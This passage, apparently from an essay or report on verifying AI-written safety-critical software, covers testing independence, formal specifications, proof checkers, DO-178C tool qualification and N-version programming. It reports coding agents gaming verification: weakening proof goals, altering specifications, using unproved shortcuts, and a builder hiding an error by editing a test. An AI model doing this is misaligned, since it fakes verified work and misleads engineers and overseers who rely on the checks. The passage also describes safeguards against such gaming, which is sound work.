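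Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, came closer to the way people use coding agents. They used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and three collections totalling 2,278 small Python tasks. They had models attempt each task ten times and kept at most one faulty program per task, the one whose fault was hardest to find. When the model wrote tests in the same conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty program, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When a fresh session wrote the tests from the task description alone, they detected 25%.

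Giving a fresh session both the description and the code did not produce statistically better tests than giving it the code alone. Prompts that made the model reason first, or question its own tests afterwards, didn't close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions produced better tests than a full description with the faulty code attached.

Neither the number of tests nor coverage explains the difference, since coverage was between 83% and 99% of lines in every arrangement. A test can reach a fault without detecting it if it triggers a wrong output but its expected result is also wrong. Tests written from the description alone often reached the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. This suggests that seeing the code affects the expected results more than the choice of inputs, as the argument for the rule predicts, although Konstantinou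 and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly. Coverage can therefore mislead a manager when the code is buggy. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a strong link between coverage and bug-finding in tests written from correct code, but found that the link is unreliable when the code is buggy.

The models missed three quarters of the faults when they worked from the description alone, partly because the faults were chosen to be difficult. Another likely reason is that wording that has misled a model once can mislead it again. The tasks were also much smaller than an avionics function. In an experiment with five models, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that taking expected results from the written specification helped somewhat, but that people still had to check them.

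For the pump, the session that writes the tests therefore shouldn't see the code or the builder's conversation. DO-178C has no explicit rule like this because it relies on using a different person. Hiding the code is easy and solves part of the problem, but a fresh session may still misread "any hour" the way the builder did, so a person should write down the expected doses before any model writes a test.

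### Specifications from the same hand as the code

A specification inferred from code can repeat the code's errors, just as an expected result inferred from code can. Inference can still be useful, as the experiment with inferred descriptions shows, and it may be the best choice for old software whose requirements nobody kept. But a pump maker already has the requirement, so it has no reason to infer it from the code.

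Deriving the specification from the requirement still leaves open who should write it. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a formal specification from a short prose requirement and then write code to meet it. An automatic verifier checked the code against the specification. They tested four models on 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

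For each problem, the researchers had also listed the obligations that a complete specification must include. A logic solver checked the model's specification against the list. A specification got no credit for a condition that excluded inputs the requirement allows, because a model could otherwise make a proof easy by ruling out the hard cases.

On average, 71.0% of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44.1% both passed and had a specification that covered the whole requirement. Almost four in ten of the verified programs had therefore met an incomplete specification. One Python function was supposed to return one value if a flag was true and another if it was false. The model's specification covered only the first case, so the verifier would have accepted any value in the second.

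Better proving didn't fix incomplete specifications. When DeepSeek V3.2 repaired its C programs using the verifier's error messages, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Asking models to list the requirement's conditions before formalising them produced more complete specifications, but these were sometimes harder to satisfy, and the number of Kimi's Rust programs that passed fell from 91 to 60. With both techniques, an average of 49.1% of programs passed with a complete specification. Claude Sonnet 5 did best of the four models, at 65.5%.

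These figures don't show that the other programs were wrong, since code can be correct in ways its specification doesn't cover. The scoring may also be too strict. In one Rust problem, a specification that described a shortened list in a single equation got credit for two of three obligations. Another that stated the new length and the unchanged elements separately got all three, though the two appear to mean much the same. The experiment also never had a second model or a person write the specification from the same prose, so it can't show how much separate authorship would help. More programs usually passed the verifier when the models worked from specifications written by the researchers, but the researchers knew exactly which obligations they meant.

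In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), Farchi, a researcher at IBM, wrote the rules for transfers in an online bank in prose and simple mathematics. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, proved that no transfer changes the total amount of money in the bank, and wrote a Python simulation. Farchi reviewed the specification and the proof but never read the code line by line. Adding scheduled transfers lengthened the program from 106 lines to 265, and the same proof still applied.

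The program also compared the total before and after each transfer. Farchi recognised that this check means little if the simulation never enters the situations that could make it fail, so he asked ChatGPT what a run should include. The list it proposed contained successful and failed transfers, different users and accounts, every stage in the life of a scheduled transfer, and several transfers in one step. Coverage of this list depends on the requirement instead of on lines of code. However, the same AI system proposed the list, wrote the code that measured coverage, and reported 100% coverage.

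The most useful finding came from the review. ChatGPT had translated the rules into Z, a formal notation for specifications, but had left out the link between users and accounts. Its version therefore allowed a transfer from an account the sender didn't own. The proof didn't reveal this, because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed it by comparing the Z with his prose, which required the sender to own the account.

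Farchi claims little more than that. Nobody proved that the Python code meets the specification, and he judged the program correct by looking at the simulation's output. He wrote the specification himself, had no comparison group, and added the Z after the code even though his method recommends the reverse order. The case shows that reviewing a specification can catch an error that a proof misses, but not how often this happens.

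A reviewer who compares a formal specification with the prose may miss whatever the prose leaves out. Farchi's rules don't settle whether a customer may transfer money from an account to itself, and the proof assumes the two accounts are different. If a program read both balances first and then wrote the reduced balance followed by the increased one, such a transfer would create money. The comparison of totals would catch this only if the simulation happened to pick the same account twice. A second person writing tests from the same prose would be more likely to notice the question, because a test of that transfer needs an expected result.

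## Proof checkers as independent verifiers

Farchi had to review ChatGPT's proof about bank transfers himself. If the proof had been in a formal language, a proof checker could have confirmed it, and it would not have mattered that an AI system wrote it. A checker doesn't interpret the requirement, so it can't repeat the builder's misreading, and deadlines don't affect its result. But it can confirm only that a proof establishes a particular statement, so the value of the check depends heavily on who wrote that statement.

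### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It takes a while to work out by hand which two smaller numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, write that constructing a formal proof can be difficult or even impossible, but checking a finished one automatically is "usually trivial".

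The proof for the pump's dose function has a step that goes from "the dose is at most 10 − D" to "D plus the dose is at most 10". The checker accepts this step because it has a rule that allows adding the same number to both sides of an inequality. If an agent wrote that D plus the dose is *less than* 10, the checker would reject the proof because no rule allows that step. The agent can find its proof by careful reasoning, by copying someone else's or by trying thousands of variations. A poor search wastes computing time, but it can't make a false statement pass, because the checker goes through every step of the proof.

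### Small kernels and automatic solvers

Proof checkers differ in how much of their own code the user has to trust. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, large routines search for a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks each step. A bug in the search routines therefore shouldn't get a false theorem accepted. Isabelle, an older system, also has a kernel.

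Other verifiers rely on automated solvers. GNATprove checks programs in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for formal analysis. It turns the code and its specification into *proof obligations*, logical statements that together show the code meets the specification if they are all true, and passes them to solvers such as CVC5 and Z3. When a solver reports that an obligation holds, GNATprove normally accepts the result without having a kernel recheck it. The user must therefore trust the solvers and the code that generates the obligations, which are much larger than a kernel. In return, users don't have to write most of the proofs themselves.

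A project can use both solvers and a proof assistant. In the security software that Philipp had AI agents write in SPARK, the solvers could not settle two proof obligations, one about the position of bytes and one about rearranging a grid of 64 bits. The agent proved both in Isabelle, and Isabelle's kernel accepted the proofs.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says. For the pump, it has at least these parts:

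| Part of the trusted base | How an error there could defeat the pump's proof |
|---|---|
| Kernel, or solvers and translation | It accepts a faulty proof |
| Assumptions | The proof assumes that the clock never goes back, but it does at the end of summer time |
| Specification | It limits the dose per clock hour instead of per 60 minutes |
| Compiler | The machine code does something different from the source code |
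| Hardware and unproved code | The memory that holds the dose record loses its contents during a battery change |

The table doesn't list who wrote the code and the proof, but authorship matters where the same agent also wrote part of the trusted base. If the agent wrote the specification, or the unproved code that reads the clock, the proof doesn't protect against the agent's mistakes in those parts.

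### What DO-333 requires before proof replaces tests

Aviation's rules for using proof in place of tests are in RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333. Brown and colleagues, who helped to draft it, described the proposed conditions in 2010. A project must show that its notation has a precise mathematical meaning and that its method of analysis is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. It must also describe and justify every assumption. (Whether the tool itself needs qualification is a separate question, and according to NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* formal methods tools had rarely gone through it.)

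Somebody must also check that the formal statement is *conservative*, meaning that any program that meets it also meets the prose requirement. A formal limit of 9 mg in any 60 minutes would be conservative for the pump's 10 mg limit. A limit of 10 mg per clock hour would not be, because it permits 20 mg in ten minutes that span two clock hours.

Structural coverage can't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run the code. But coverage helps engineers notice missing requirements and code that has no purpose, so DO-333 needs another way to find them. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the four activities that replace coverage. Engineers must prove each requirement completely and verify the proofs' assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can produce. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions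 for every output. They must show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't. Finally, they must review the code by hand for anything that no requirement calls for, because no practical formal tool can find all of it.

Ben's sentence about the thrust reversers doesn't specify what happens when an aircraft touches down and takes off again, and the check for missing outputs would have exposed that gap. Anyone putting the sentence into logic would have to choose an output for that case. If Ana did it, she would leave the permission flag set, and the requirements would then be complete but wrong. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't solve the general problem of finding every missing requirement. They also observe that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. That was true of avionics code that people had written and tested at great expense,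 but it may not hold for code an agent produces in an afternoon.

Proofs usually cover source code, but the aircraft runs object code, so the project must also show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. Some tests are still compulsory. According to *Relation to safety standards*, a summary by the tool vendor AbsInt, if engineers use any low-level tests to check a component's low-level requirements, the entire component goes back to ordinary coverage analysis.

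Airbus used proof this way before DO-333 existed, by agreement with the regulators. For parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M aircraft, engineers wrote each function's low-level requirements in logic during design, and a proof tool checked the C code against them. This replaced some of the tests of individual functions. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, say that it took less effort overall, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat after a change, but they give no figures for Airbus. Airbus kept the high-level requirements in prose and continued to test against them. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, recommends a similar use of SPARK in *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, with formal specifications as the low-level requirements and less testing in return.

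### Agents working under a prover

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in his study. An agent was given a prose description or a published standard, wrote the formal specification, code and tests, and revised them until GNATprove and the tests passed. A human supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, specifications or proof steps. Philipp changed models mainly to save money and noticed no difference in quality, as one would expect if the verifier matters more than the builder, but he didn't measure quality.

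GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations. Of these, 5,039 belong to a *hash map* (a structure for looking up stored data) whose code and specification came from people, which leaves 44,241 for the agents' work. The totals give little idea of what the proofs established, because that varied from one component to another:

| Component | What GNATprove proved | Other checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
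| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 (established cryptography) | Full functional correctness | Published test vectors | 34,820, including the next row |
| Post-quantum cryptography | No run-time errors | Published test vectors | Included above |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | strongSwan | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | Test vectors, OpenSSL, a public chat server | 3,496 |
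| Certificate authority | Correct parsing; otherwise no run-time errors | Unit tests, use over TLS | 2,696 |
| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | OpenSSH | 1,190 |
| Hash map, written by people | Full functional correctness | Unit tests | 5,039 |

*Full functional correctness* means that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. *Absence of run-time errors* means that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses memory before giving it a value. That rules out many security holes but does not guarantee a correct answer, since a pump function that always returned 50 mg could be free of run-time errors.

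Two defects remained in the proved code. One was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme for exchanging keys, which packs a message into a list of numbers. The agent's encoder always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof obligation held, and the smallest set passed its *known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published results. The known-answer tests for the larger sets exposed the fault.

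The other error was in SSH, where both ends of a connection derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped the middle two, and GNATprove did not flag the swap. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people, succeeded because it didn't depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent's program had connected only to another copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the encrypted messages would have worked.

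In both cases, the check that worked took its expected result from somebody other than the agent. GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors for these two components, so no proof obligation covered the number of bits or the order of the hash. Philipp describes the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "incomplete" would be more precise than "wrong". The study documents no case of an agent misreading a standard, formalising the misreading and proving its code against it. That could still have happened unnoticed, since the agents wrote every specification except the hash map's, and human review was the main safeguard. It is least likely in the fully proved cryptography, where published test vectors provided an independent check.

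The agent also sometimes weakened what it had to prove instead of fixing the code, and Philipp relied on instructions and human review to prevent this.

His estimate that agents reduce the effort of supervision and verification by a factor of 20 to 40 rests on one comparison, which he calls illustrative only. A junior SPARK developer spent about six weeks, or 240 working hours, on an implementation of FrodoKEM comparable to the agent's, which needed about six hours of supervision. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 if more of the review and preparation is counted. The comparison covers one developer and one component, which was proved only to be free of run-time errors and contained the faulty encoder. There is no equivalent comparison for the fully proved functions, where people spend much more of their effort on the proofs.

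### Benchmarks that fix the specification

A benchmark can stop agents from weakening the specifications their code must meet. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 software repositories in Lean, adapted from real projects, with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. An agent must write the code and prove that it meets every specification in the repository. The grader extracts only the parts the agent may edit and inserts them into a fresh copy, which discards any change to a specification. Lean also lets a user declare a statement true without proof, so the grader accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

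The grader rejected 368 results under that rule. Most relied on a Lean command that compiles and runs a check instead of passing a proof to the kernel. One agent used it to show that each of 58 characters is unchanged after encoding and decoding. The claim was true, but accepting the result would have added Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting completed two each. GPT-5.5's best run proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories, because code can still violate a specification that hasn't been proved. Every configuration failed to complete the same ten repositories. These results probably understate what agents can do now, because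 the time limit cut off some runs and stronger models have since appeared.

The specifications needed checking too. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, or that it conflicted with another specification or with the reference code. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, all of which had passed earlier checks. For example, one required a decoder to treat "=" as padding, and another required it to reject the same character. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, so using a second company's agent added only five. The method can't flag the pump's cap on each clock hour, because a program can easily satisfy that specification, and a correct reference program would satisfy it too.

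Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same two safeguards to train a model in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Each attempt received a reward based mainly on the share of proof obligations it met. A complete proof scored between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. An attempt that altered the specification scored below zero, and one that assumed what it should have proved scored −2 or less, so both forms of cheating scored lower than an honest partial proof.

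After training, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote verified code for 93.5% of the unseen tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small programs, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks are based on real changes to Python projects, its score rose from 56.3% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, scored 97.6% on DafnyBench and 97.3% on SWE-Proof. The Qwen figures are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues reported whichever version of the model did best on the unseen tasks. In Rust, which its training did not include, the model scored only 36.6%.

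A proof can also be about the wrong program. In the SWE-Proof tasks, the agent proves a small Python program correct that captures the required behaviour, not the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues also asked for a repair to the real project, the proof succeeded in 88.1% of cases, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. Proving a model of the pump's dose function correct would leave the same gap unless the pump ran the code in the proof.

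### What proof leaves to someone else

When a proof checker can confirm that code meets its specification, the same agent can write both the code and the proof. If Ana's low-level requirements were written in logic, the agent that wrote the reverser software could also prove that it meets them, and the checker could replace Chloe's comparison of the code with the requirements. It wouldn't matter whether the agent had a stake in the result or shared its training with every other agent on the project. DO-178C allows a tool to do the equivalent of an independent person's check, and a proof checker fits that description better than a second session of a model does.

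The checker could not replace Ben, who has to decide whether the low-level requirements reflect what he meant by "once". Proof adds no independence to that decision. If the agent has misread "any hour", a better prover will only help it prove the wrong statement sooner, so someone other than the agent still has to compare the formal statement with the prose.

A different builder, or at least an outside source of expected results, is also still needed for whatever the specification omits. One repository in the Lean benchmark contains a program that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference version uses an efficient 409-line method that is hard to reason about. In three of the four configurations, the agent replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met every specification. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, there are more than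 two billion billion assignments to try, but no specification mentioned speed. The pump's specification has a worse gap, because a function that always returns zero would satisfy it with a very short proof but give the patient no drug.

A proof doesn't remove the builder's conflict of interest over Friday's deadline either. The builder can no longer hide the 10.3 mg rounding error by editing one test, but may be able to raise the limit in the specification instead. So the pump maker needs someone else to control the specification and run the checker on a fresh copy, as the benchmark's grader does.

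For software that implements a public standard, Philipp suggests that the standards body publish a formal specification alongside the prose. An agent that swapped two values in the SSH key derivation would then be unable to prove that its code meets the specification, which would come from people with no connection to the builder. Nobody publishes a formal specification for a particular pump and drug, so the manufacturer's own clinicians and engineers have to decide what "any hour" means.

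## Tool qualification under DO-330 and language models

Once a proof checker has accepted a proof about the dose function, the pump maker may want to stop testing that function. Its engineers would then depend on the checker, which may itself have bugs. A manufacturer of airborne software that wants to rely on a program in this way must first show that the program does its job. This process is called *tool qualification*, and its rules are in DO-330, which RTCA and EUROCAE published alongside DO-178C.

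The 1992 edition of DO-178 covered tools in its main text. According to Pothon, the committee that revised it considered its tool guidance needlessly hard to apply and not detailed enough. The committee also saw no reason to limit the guidance to aircraft, so it wrote DO-330 as a separate document that makers of spacecraft, cars or medical devices can use too.

### When a tool needs qualification

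Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and if nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. A compiler automates the translation of source code into object code, but engineers test the object code, which can reveal translation errors. Projects can therefore use an unqualified compiler even for Level A software.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how the project uses it. TASKING, which sells compilers and debuggers, explains in *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026) that an engineer who uses a debugger informally may not need to qualify it, but the project may have to qualify the same debugger if it uses the debugger's data as evidence of structural coverage. Each project has to make its own case and can't substitute a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV, which many other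 industries accept. The manufacturer remains responsible even when the vendor supplies ready-made test cases.

### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools, such as code generators, that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the airborne software. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could fail to detect an error, and differ in how the project uses the result.

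A program that searches source code for sums too large for the aircraft's computer to store falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces a reviewer's search. If the engineers also drop some of their tests with extreme inputs because the program found nothing, it falls under criterion 2, since they are using its result to justify skipping work other than the step it automates.

The criterion and the software level together give a *tool qualification level* (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5:

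| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and its result excuses other work | Criterion 3: could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At Level A, a code generator must meet the strictest qualification level, while a simple checker needs to meet only the least strict. This makes sense if the checker's failures are independent of the errors in the code, because a missed error does harm only when the code contains one. The reasoning is weaker when one language model both writes and checks the code, because it may miss the same errors it introduced.

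TQL-1 requires the tool's makers to develop it about as rigorously as DO-178C requires for Level A software. They must write requirements for the tool, trace its design and code back to them, derive tests from them, and measure coverage. People other than the authors must do many of the checks. The project that uses the tool must also show that the tool works in that project's setting.

At TQL-5, the project writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool must do for this project, and then checks the tool against them in the setup it will use. The project doesn't need to know how the tool was built. TASKING explains that these requirements must be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that the tool's output matches the activity it replaces. The setup matters because a working tool can give wrong results if its settings are wrong. If the overflow checker assumes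 32-bit integers and the aircraft's computer uses 16-bit ones, it will accept a sum of 40,000, although the largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767.

TASKING also says that civil aviation doesn't accept a record of successful use in place of verifying the tool. So a manufacturer can't argue that a language model is dependable because millions of programmers use it. IEEE 1012, by contrast, exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history.

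### Three cases at Level A

Suppose Ana's team is again writing the Level A software that permits an aircraft's thrust reversers to deploy, and considers several ways of using a language model or a proof checker:

| What the team accepts without checking | Criterion | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because people verify all the model's code | None | None |
| The model's code | 1 | TQL-1 |
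| A model's report that the code meets its requirements, in place of a person's review | 3 | TQL-5 |
| A proof checker's result, in place of a person's review | 3 | TQL-5 |
| A proof checker's result, in place of the review and the low-level tests | 2 | TQL-4 |

**Code that people verify in full.** A language model writes the source code from the low-level requirements. Chloe compares all of it with those requirements, other engineers test the object code, and the team meets every other Level A objective as if Ana had written the code. The model automates the coding, but people verify its output, so DO-178C doesn't require any evidence about the model. If the model is poor, the team loses time but must produce the same evidence.

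A project can easily lose this exemption. If Chloe, the reviewer, asks a model whether the code matches the requirements and accepts the answer, that model becomes a verification tool and needs qualification at TQL-5. Until somebody qualifies it, its answer doesn't count as a review, so nobody has verified the code as the standard specifies. The model that wrote the code then needs qualification at TQL-1, the strictest level.

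If the model's code goes into the aircraft's software without anyone reading it, running all the tests doesn't avoid TQL-1 at Level A, because DO-178C also requires somebody to compare the source code with the low-level requirements, and the team has skipped that step. The standard doesn't require that comparison at Level D, so a Level D project can leave the model's code unread, test it against the high-level requirements and have nothing to qualify.

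Suppose that, in place of tests, an agent writes a proof that its code meets the low-level requirements, and a proof checker accepts the proof. The agent doesn't need to be qualified for writing the proof, because the checker checks every step. The checker only accepts or rejects the proof, and that result never becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 doesn't apply to the checker.

The checker needs TQL-5 if the team keeps its low-level tests and uses the checker only in place of Chloe's comparison. If the team also drops the tests, it is using the checker's result to justify skipping a second verification step, and the checker needs TQL-4. A manufacturer might argue that TQL-5 is still enough because DO-333 treats proof as another way to do what the tests do, so the team skips nothing beyond the step the checker automates. The regulator would have to accept that reading. Either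 level is realistic for a checker with a small kernel, since its job is precise. The team can give it valid and faulty proofs and see whether it accepts only the valid ones.

Dropping the tests also affects the compiler, which didn't need to be qualified as long as the tests ran on its object code. The team must now either show in some other way that the compiler preserved the proved properties or qualify the compiler, which at Level A means TQL-1.

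### What stands between a language model and TQL-1

Some of the obstacles to qualifying a language model as a generator are practical, and a determined manufacturer could remove them. For example, the same prompt can produce different code each time, because the system normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. Engineers can set it to always take the most probable word, but the output can still vary because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on the hardware and on how the supplier groups its customers' requests. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own computers can control both.

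Another obstacle is that vendors change and withdraw their models. An older edition of NASA's software handbook tells projects to validate every version of a code generator they use, and an aircraft's software may need maintenance for decades. A manufacturer can solve this by keeping its own copy of a model whose *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. It would also have to freeze the instructions, search functions and other programs a coding agent uses, since all of them affect the code.

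Fixing the weights and the sampling makes the tool repeatable. An engineer can then reproduce a fault and investigate it, but still can't infer from a successful test how the model will handle a different input. A model that always writes correct code for "once both main wheels have been on the ground for 0.2 seconds" may always write faulty code for the same rule in slightly different words.

This leaves the manufacturer with no operational requirements to test the model against, which is a harder problem. A requirement like "the code must do what the sentence means" can't be verified unless a person decides what each sentence means. If the manufacturer accepted only requirements written in formal logic, a proof checker could check whether each program the model writes satisfies its formula, and nobody would need to qualify the model.

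A manufacturer might instead try to measure how often the model makes mistakes. If it writes *n* test functions without a fault, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the fault rate *p* is below the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 faultless functions, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a system of 1,000 functions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one fault. To bring that chance down to 1%, the rate would have to be one in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 faultless functions, each checked by someone who knows the right answer. The test functions would also have to resemble the project's. It would be far less work to check the 1,000 functions that will actually fly.

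TQL-1 also requires evidence about how the makers built the tool, which fixing the weights doesn't provide. Engineers can trace a line in a conventional generator to a requirement, but nobody wrote a language model's billions of weights to meet particular requirements. Coverage of the short program that runs the weights shows almost nothing about the model's behaviour. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page in the agency's handbook, accepts that traditional code coverage doesn't apply to neural networks and asks projects to show that each component of the network affects the output. The page is about AI inside a system, but the same problem applies to a tool.

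A model that only reviews code would need TQL-5, which doesn't require evidence about how the model was developed. The model would still need verifiable requirements. Engineers could test a requirement such as "report every place where the code departs from the low-level requirements" by planting faults, but current models would probably fail. In Sion and April's experiment, even the better set of AI-written tests missed 5% of the planted faults. The manufacturer could instead require the model to find 95% of faults, but the team would still have to review the code for the rest. Human reviewers like Chloe also miss faults, but DO-178C doesn't require them to be qualified.

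### Conventional code generators

Some conventional generators do reach the strictest level, such as SCADE Suite KCG, a commercial product that turns block diagrams into C code. NASA's *Auto-Generation Software Inputs* describes generated software as the result of translating a model of the system's behaviour into code. "Model" here means a precise design, such as a diagram of blocks and signals. The makers of a generator can list every kind of block, specify the code for each and test them one by one, and the diagram leaves nothing for the generator to interpret.

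Even so, the older edition of NASA's handbook quotes a 2009 judgement by two researchers that code generators are typically not qualified, so engineers still have to test the generated code in full. Engineers therefore usually use a conventional generator as in the first of Ana's cases.

The design contains everything that determines the code, so projects typically keep the design and the generator under strict version control and treat the code as disposable, regenerating it when the design changes. This would be dangerous with a language model, because only the code records how the model interpreted "once" in Ben's sentence. If Ana changed another part of the prompt and regenerated the code, the model might interpret the word differently without anyone noticing. A project therefore has to control AI-written code as carefully as code that people wrote.

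NASA learned a related lesson on the International Space Station, whose developers used a code generator called Matrix X. In its record of the lesson, the agency warns of serious problems if a project doesn't control the versions of the generator and the generated code, or doesn't verify that code unit by unit. Changing the generated code by hand can make the problems worse. A project can forbid such changes with a conventional generator, but engineers often edit a coding agent's code between its turns.

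### Positions in 2025 and 2026

NASA has the most specific official rules. Its current software engineering requirements, NASA (2022), expire in March 2027. Under the rule on automatically generated code, a project manager must plan how to validate the generator, define the limits of its use, and compare its actual use with the plan. The project must also verify the generated code to the same standards as code written by hand, a phrase that NASA added in a later revision. This verification requirement is stricter than DO-330, under which qualifying a generator at TQL-1 can remove the need for some verification of its output. It suits language models well because it works however unreliable the generator is. The requirement to validate the generator is much harder to meet.

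NASA also requires projects to use validated and accredited analysis tools to qualify flight software. This requirement seems to cover a language model if a project wants to count the model's reviews as evidence.

NASA's handbook page on AI recommends that projects limit AI to uses that aren't safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case. The page is mostly about AI that runs inside a system, and it's unclear whether the recommendation covers a coding agent used on the ground to write ordinary code. The page links to the rule on generated code, so the two presumably apply together. NASA writes that no provable means yet exists to certify AI for safety-critical roles, but that a project may use AI in safety-critical code if it vets its plan for development, training and testing. In practice, projects seem to need permission case by case.

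In a May 2026 article, NASA's safety office was more direct about AI as a tool. Qualified staff must review and approve whatever AI generates, and projects should record the versions and reviewers. Where AI affects the derivation of requirements, verification or the analysis of test data, projects should plan for traceability, reproducibility and independent assessment. The article's examples of AI-generated material are plans, checklists, code comments and links to evidence, not flight code.

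Seres (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk on aerospace software. He said a project can either label everything a language model produces and track whether somebody has reviewed it, or qualify the model under DO-330, which he called "currently not feasible for LLMs". His company, Astra Labs, sells software that uses AI to check a project's documents, so it has an interest in the first option. His slides don't explain in detail why qualification isn't feasible, but the difficulties with requirements and development evidence support his claim, and stronger models since then haven't removed those difficulties.

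He also gave an extreme example of a test derived from the code. A model is asked to test a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, and it gets the expected temperature by calling the same function. An engineer who relied on that test without reading it would be using a verification tool that cannot detect any wrong conversion.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) sort uses of language models by how autonomous the model is, how much its output affects the system, and how easily people can observe that output. The last two correspond roughly to the software level in DO-330 and to whether anyone verifies the tool's output. They also examine how engineers come to trust such tools, and warn against both relying on them too much and rejecting them without good reason.

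DO-178C already allows an unqualified language model to write code, but only if people verify that code, and they may do so less carefully if they rely on the model too much. A reviewer who has read 200 of the model's functions without finding a fault may skim the next one, and the project will then be relying on code from an unqualified tool that nobody has properly checked. NASA's page on AI suggests measuring how often people overrule an AI system and how long they spend on each task. A manufacturer could measure the same things for its reviewers, and occasionally plant a fault to see whether they still find it.

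## Whether separately written versions fail separately

Because a reviewer may skim a model's 200th function, a manufacturer could have several builders write that function and then compare the results. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. Every program runs on every input, and a small voting program passes on the majority's answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, adapting it from hardware, where engineers install spare copies of a part in case one breaks. Copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so the teams have to write different ones.

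The potential gain is large. Suppose that three versions of the pump's dose function each fail on one input in 1,000, and that their failures are unrelated. The vote goes wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same input, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

where p is 1/1,000. That is about three in a million, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

A vote between two versions can't settle which one is right, but a difference between them shows that something is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. The system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Some researchers also hoped to save money on testing by using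 two versions as test oracles for each other, running both on a huge number of inputs and assuming that any answer they agreed on was right.

All these uses depend on separately written versions rarely failing on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

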